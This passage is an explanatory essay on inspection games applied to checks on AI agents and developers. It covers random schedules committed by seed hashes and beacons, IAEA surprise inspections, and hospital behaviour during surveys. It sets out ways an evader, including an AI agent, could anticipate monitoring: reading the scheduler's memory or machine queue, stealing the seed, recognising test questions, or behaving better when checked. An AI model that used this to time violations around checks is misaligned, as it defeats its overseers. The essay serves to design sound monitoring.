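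Lazear explains in an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), that secrecy therefore works better when police are plentiful or fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding, and announcing the location works better when patrols are thin and fines are low. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Pupils who find learning difficult learn more if they know what the exam will cover, while a less specific exam suits more advanced pupils.

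If a weekly check can detect a violation for two days after it occurs, an evader who can't predict the date has roughly a two-in-seven chance of being caught. The check deters the evader only if the penalty is more than 3.5 times the gain. If the penalty is only three times the gain, the evader will take the risk on any day, whereas a fixed Monday check would at least deter violations that would still be visible on Monday. This calculation assumes that evaders weigh the odds correctly and all have the same amount to gain. In practice, an unpredictable check would probably deter some evaders and not others.

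Police can also combine the two approaches. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that short periods of intense enforcement can be part of the best strategy. In the speeding example, the police could announce that they will patrol 10 miles somewhere within a particular 40-mile stretch. Drivers there would face a 25% chance of a fine, or an expected fine of $25, so those who value speeding at $20 would slow down for all 40 miles. A regulator with few staff could similarly concentrate its checks on a few deployments at a time.

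An operator can also announce that checks will take place without saying when or where. The Rajasthan researchers used their model to simulate a campaign of 20 checkpoints spread over three roads. Drink-driving fell by 36% if drivers had to discover the campaign for themselves, and by 47% if the police announced that it had begun without saying where the checkpoints would be. These simulated results depend on the model's estimates of what drivers believed, but they suggest that an operator may deter more violations by publicising its checks while keeping the exact times secret.

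## Unpredictable timing that can be verified afterwards

An operator that keeps its check times secret still has to decide how often to run the checks. Outsiders who never saw a timetable also need a way to confirm later that the operator ran every check that was due.

### How often a check must run to deter a violation

Suppose an evader gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects and ends up losing *L* if a check catches it. In any one period, a check takes place with probability *p* and notices a violation with probability *q*. The evader's expected return from a violation is then

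(1 − *pq*)*g* − *pqL*

The evader has no reason to go ahead once this is zero or less, which happens when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*q*(*g* + *L*))

With *g* = 1, *L* = 9 and *q* = 0.8, the threshold is 1/8, so checking one period in eight, chosen at random, is enough. For a check that never misses (*q* = 1), the formula agrees with a general result in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*. *L* is a net loss, after the evader has given up the gain. A speeding driver who keeps the benefit of speeding and pays a fine fits the same formula if the fine equals *g* + *L*.

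The table shows how often checks must run when the gain is 1.

| Loss if caught | Check notices 80% of violations | Check notices 40% of violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 12.5% of periods | 25% |
| 3 | 31% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | No rate is enough |

In the last case, even a check in every period would catch only 40% of violations. An evader with as much to lose as to gain is deterred only when the chance of being caught reaches 50%, so the operator would have to improve the check or raise the penalty.

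The formula can be hard to apply. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) acknowledge in *Inspection Games over Time* that in many applications analysts can estimate the gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all. A regulator inspecting a company can at least start from the fine and the value of an earlier release. It's unclear what the equivalent numbers would be for an AI agent, so an operator worried about its own agents should check more often than the formula suggests.

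### What an evader learns by counting checks

The formula also assumes that the chance of a check never changes. An inspector with a fixed number of visits can't guarantee that, because each visit leaves fewer for later. Dresher studied how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). Avenhaus and Krieger say this was probably the first true inspection game in the open literature.

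The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The evader can violate once and sees whether the inspector came in the first period. An undetected violation is worth +1 to the evader, a detected one −1, and compliance 0. Suppose the inspector comes in the first period with probability *p*.

- If the evader violates at once, it gets +1 when the inspector stays away and −1 when the inspector comes. On average this is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*.
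- If the evader waits and the inspector comes, no inspections are left and the evader can safely violate in the second period. If the inspector hasn't come, an inspection in the second period is certain, so the evader complies. On average, waiting is worth *p*.

The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives *p* = 1/3. The evader then expects 1/3 whatever it does. Tossing a coin would be worse for the inspector, because at *p* = 1/2 the evader would wait and expect 1/2.

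The evader has an advantage because it can see when the inspector has no inspections left. If it couldn't, the inspector could choose when to inspect by tossing a coin, and a violation in either period would have an even chance of detection and an expected value of zero. Hiding the inspection therefore reduces the evader's expected payoff in this game by a third of the value of a successful violation. Hiding a check is difficult for a team of inspectors at a gate, but much easier for a program that reads a copy of the logs.

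A longer period makes the problem worse. With one inspection in 12 months and the same payoffs, von Stengel's solution gives each of the first 11 months an inspection probability of 1/13 and the last month 2/13. The evader's expected gain is 11/13, or about 0.85. Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best probabilities don't depend on how many violations the evader plans or has already got away with, as long as each penalty is proportional to the gain at stake. The inspector can therefore use these probabilities without knowing what happened in uninspected periods.

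An inspector can do better by announcing the probabilities of inspection and letting a random device make each decision. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. A rational evader responds to this commitment by complying as long as inspections remain. If a detected violation in the two-period game is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves the evader's expected gain unchanged.

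The commitment has to be credible, because an inspector who expects compliance would rather not inspect, and an evader who suspects this will violate. Von Stengel therefore describes the randomizing device as a roulette wheel with a "verifiable probability". He also suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public random device, instead of a fixed number. This suits automated checks, because an extra run takes few resources. If every hour has the same chance of a check, however many have already run, an evader can't wait for the checks to run out.

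### Random hours compared with a fixed Monday

Suppose the imaginary developer replaces its Monday test with one that can start in any of the year's 8,760 hours, each with a chance of 1 in 168. On average that is one test every seven days. A violation that remains visible for two days escapes if none of those 48 hours has a test, which has a probability of

(167/168)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.75

The test therefore catches about 25% of such violations. An evader who knows the rate and the time of every past test can't improve their chances, because each hour's draw is independent of the others. The fixed weekly test catches 29% of evaders who don't know the schedule and none of those who do.

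The drawback is that the gaps between tests and the number of tests per year both vary. About 5% of the gaps will be longer than three weeks, which means two or three in a typical year. The number of tests in a year will usually fall between 38 and 66, which complicates budgeting.

The developer might prefer to run exactly one test a week, at a random hour. That makes the gaps between tests more even but brings back the problem in Dresher's game. If this week's test runs on Tuesday morning and an evader notices it, the evader faces no risk of another test until Monday.

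### A secret schedule that outsiders can check later

To let outsiders find skipped tests afterwards, the developer can commit to its secret schedule without revealing it:

1. In December 2026, the developer picks a secret random number, called the seed, and publishes its hash. It also publishes the rule that will turn the seed into a schedule.
2. The rule names the value that a randomness beacon will issue at 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027. Until then, not even the developer can work out the schedule.
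3. For each hour *t* of the year, a scheduling program computes *u*ₜ = H(seed, beacon value, *t*) and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1. If *u*ₜ is below 1/168, a test starts in that hour.
4. After each test, the developer adds the hash of the results to its tamper-evident log, and an outside party timestamps the entry.
5. In January 2028, the developer publishes the seed. Anyone can hash it, compare the hash with the one from December 2026, repeat all 8,760 draws and compare the resulting schedule with the log.

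For example, the draws for three successive hours might be 0.4127, 0.0031 and 0.0712. Only the second is below 1/168 (about 0.0060), so only that hour has a test. If the full schedule contains 55 tests and the log contains 53, the verifier knows which two are missing, and the developer can't claim that they weren't due. A test in the log that isn't in the schedule also needs an explanation, since it may have been a rehearsal.

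The developer must publish the hash before it knows the beacon value. Otherwise, it could try seeds until one left the fortnight around a product release free of tests. A random schedule leaves any particular fortnight free of tests about 13% of the time, so this would take about seven attempts, whereas publishing the hash first allows only one.

| Attempted cheat | What prevents or exposes it |
| --- | --- |
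| Choosing a seed that gives a convenient schedule | The beacon issues its value after the developer has committed to the seed |
| Saying that a skipped test was never due | The revealed seed reproduces the schedule |
| Revealing a different seed at the end of the year | Its hash doesn't match the published one |
| Committing to several seeds and revealing the best one | The rule allows one commitment a year, in a log that independent witnesses sign |
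| Inventing the missing tests in January | Their timestamps are too late |
| Claiming to have lost the seed | A regulator holds a sealed copy; without one, every test counts as missing |

The seed has to be long, such as a random 256-bit number. If it had only six digits, an agent could hash all one million possibilities within seconds and find the one that matches the published hash.

With a yearly seed, an outsider may have to wait until January to learn that the developer skipped a test in March. A new seed each month would cut the wait to a few weeks, and a stolen seed would expose only one month of the schedule. The developer can safely publish the times of past tests throughout the year, because no one can use them to predict later draws.

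### Who must not know the seed

From 1 January, anyone with the seed can calculate every test time for the rest of the year, so nobody who would benefit from a missed violation should have it. Who would benefit depends on the check.

If the developer is checking on its own AI agents, a small security team can hold the seed. The agents must not be able to read the scheduling program's memory, its backups or the team's messages. This takes some care if the agents help maintain the company's servers.

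With the misuse test, the developer itself may be trying to evade it. In that case, a regulator or an outside test owner should choose the seed, publish its hash and send the questions, so that the developer learns of each test only when the questions arrive. The regulator would also have to prove that it kept to the schedule, which it could do by revealing the seed in the same way.

Even a trustworthy holder can leak the seed or have it stolen. The rule can limit the damage by using a new beacon value every hour instead of one value for the whole year. The holder then can't tell that a test is due until the hour begins, so a stolen seed gives no advance warning. This works only for checks that can start automatically, since nobody can book staff or machines beforehand.

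With hourly beacon values, the developer could drop the seed and let each value alone decide whether a check starts. Anyone could then verify the schedule the same day, but an evader could also watch the beacon. If the check reads logs from the past two days, that warning comes too late to help the evader, as long as nobody can alter the logs. But if the check measures how a model is behaving now, the developer could switch on stricter filters as soon as the value appeared, so the seed is worth its complications for such checks.

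### Surprise inspections of nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to detect any diversion of material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes random inspections, whose dates the agency picks at random, from short notice inspections, for which it gives less warning than the normal minimum. That minimum is 24 hours for facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for others. A short notice random inspection combines the two. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections with no advance warning.

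In the example of the imaginary developer, suppose an evader always knows whether a test will take place in the next 24 hours, and starts a two-day violation only when none will. Random tests averaging one a week then catch about 13% of violations, compared with 25% without warning. With 48 hours' warning, they catch none. Warning reduces detection less when violations leave traces that last for months.

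At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA's short notice random inspections depend on "mailbox declarations", in which the operator submits its operating data in near real time. According to the glossary, the aim is to verify 100% of domestic transfers of material. Presumably, an operator that has already filed its figures can't adjust them when inspectors appear, so visits on a few random days test the figures for every day. AI developers could do the same by filing the hash of each hour's agent log before the draw for that hour. They then couldn't change the log without detection after learning that someone will read it.

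The agency must also deal with "borrowing", in which two plants pass the same material between them so that inspectors count it twice. It can inspect both plants at about the same time or, at fuel fabrication plants, carry out random inspections at short notice. A developer with 50 deployments could similarly move its strictest filters to whichever deployment was due for a test. Choosing the deployment at random, as well as the hour, would make this harder.

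At some uranium enrichment plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, IAEA inspectors can enter the centrifuge area at short notice to look around, take samples and check seals, under terms that protect sensitive details of the process. AI developers have a similar concern about secrecy, and often object that surprise visits would expose trade secrets.

Under some of the IAEA's rules, operators can tell when no routine inspection will come. The standard agreement allows at most one routine inspection a year at a facility with only a small amount of nuclear material. After that inspection, the operator knows that no other routine one will follow that year, like the evader in Dresher's game, although the agency can still seek a special inspection. The IAEA also evaluates whether it conducted the activities it had planned. However, its definition of a random inspection requires only a random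 date and includes nothing like a published hash that would let a state confirm the date was random.

### When random timing adds little

Surprise inspections matter less when evidence of a violation lasts. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse European stores of spent reactor fuel, where inspectors may visit after each of the first three quarters of the year. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that a full inventory at the end of the year will reveal any theft the inspectors missed.

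If the inspectors make one visit and overlook nothing, their best plan is to go after the first quarter with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2, and after the third with probability 1/6. A thief who plans the theft at the start of the year can then expect to go undetected for at most five and a half months. If the inspectors always went at mid-year, the thief could go undetected for six months. Random timing shortens this by only about two weeks, whereas for the two-day violation it raised the chance of detection from zero to 25%.

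The same analysis shows the tradeoff between frequent and thorough inspections. A store holds 100 sealed casks, and a thief has to break one seal. To keep the expected time to detection at six months, inspectors can check 84 seals on a single visit, 50 on each of two visits, or 46 on each of three. The single visit requires the fewest seal checks in total, but at five minutes a seal it takes seven hours. A day's visit may leave only two or three hours for checking seals. A developer deciding between one complete scan of its logs and several partial ones faces a similar choice.

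Avenhaus and Krieger say that serious applications of game-theoretic models like these are still rare, and that the IAEA doesn't currently use them to set its inspection frequencies. They also point out that inspectors can't always get into a plant at the time a model specifies, such as 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday. An automated scan can run at such times.

### Hospitals during an inspection week

People cannot prepare for the date of an unannounced inspection, but they may still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals through unannounced inspections, which last about a week and take place every 18 to 36 months.

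*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

| | Died within 30 days, inspection weeks | Died within 30 days, other weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
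| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 percentage points lower |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 percentage points lower |

The adjusted difference for all hospitals was about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real reduction was larger than 99.5% of the reductions found with shuffled dates. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small. Mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

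Since the hospitals didn't know the date, staff most likely became more careful when the inspectors arrived. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compares this to traffic slowing down when drivers see a police officer. The researchers don't know which changes in behaviour lowered mortality, and they found no significant difference in other measures, such as one type of hospital infection. The extra care was good for patients, but it meant the inspectors saw a slightly safer hospital than usual. The inspection cycle is another weakness, because a hospital that has just been inspected can expect about 18 months without another inspection.

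The misuse test could have the same problem even if it starts at a random hour. If 400 harmful requests arrive from the regulator's account within 70 minutes, the developer can tighten its filters after the first few. The regulator could instead draw a separate random moment for each request and send them from ordinary-looking accounts. Over a week, 400 requests average one every 25 minutes, so the developer would see no obvious start to react to. The score would then cover a week instead of a morning. The regulator would have to record which model version answered each request, in case the developer updated the model during the test.

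### Other ways a check can give itself away

Preparation can reveal a check before it starts. If a scan needs 20 extra machines and the developer reserves them six hours ahead, any agent that can see the queue for machines has six hours' warning. The developer could reserve the same machines every day and use them for other work when no scan is due. Staff needed for a test could also have a regular rota that doesn't depend on the draws.

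A leaked schedule is hard to detect because every test still runs on time and the log still matches the schedule. But once the seed is public, the verifier has an exact list of test times and can look for changes in behaviour around them, much as Zou did with pollution on sampling days. If the agents' attempts at unauthorised actions drop in the hours before each check, somebody probably knew it was coming. To see such a drop, the verifier needs a continuous second record, such as the host's log, because the checks don't cover the hours between them.

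The people who run the scheduling program are a particular risk. They can't cancel a test without leaving a gap that will show once the seed is revealed, but they could still delay it by half an hour or warn a colleague. Requiring each test to start within a fixed number of minutes would expose the delay, though no record is certain to expose the warning. The best protection is to give them as little notice as possible by using hourly beacon values.

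Random timing doesn't stop a model from recognising test questions. Scanning past logs partly avoids this problem because it gives the agent no test to recognise while it is acting. The agent may still suspect that someone will read the logs later, but it has no particular moment at which to behave better.

### A fixed core with random additions

Random checks work better than fixed ones against short violations but worse against long ones. The table shows the chance of catching an evader who knows the fixed dates and the random rate, assuming that a check detects every violation still visible.

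| Schedule | Tests a year | Traces last 2 days | Traces last 7 days | Traces last 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, every week | 52 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, one a week on average | About 52 | 25% | 63% | 87% |
| Fixed every two weeks, plus random tests averaging one every two weeks | About 52 | 13% | 39% | 100% |
| Fixed every week, plus random tests averaging one a week | About 104 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

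The third schedule costs about the same as the first two. It is weakest against violations that last about a week, because an evader can start one just after a fixed test. Against two-day violations, its 13% chance of detection is slightly above the 12.5% needed to deter the evader in the first example, who stood to lose nine times the possible gain. The fourth schedule does at least as well as the others in every column, and its extra cost may be acceptable for an automated test.

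A fixed core of tests also limits the gap between tests, and outsiders can notice a missing fixed test on the day it was due, without waiting for anyone to reveal a seed. A regulator could sensibly require a published core as a minimum, with random tests added at a rate that reflects how much an evader could gain.

Running both fixed and random tests also allows their results to be compared. Both should use the same question bank and protocol, so that only the timing differs. Suppose the model complies with 3% of harmful requests in the fixed tests and would comply with 4% at other times. With 400 requests per test, about 13 tests of each kind would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference, if the answers are independent. On the fourth schedule, the developer would have that many results after about three months. A clear gap would suggest that someone was preparing for the fixed dates.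 Finding no gap would be less informative, because a model that recognises the questions would score equally well on both.
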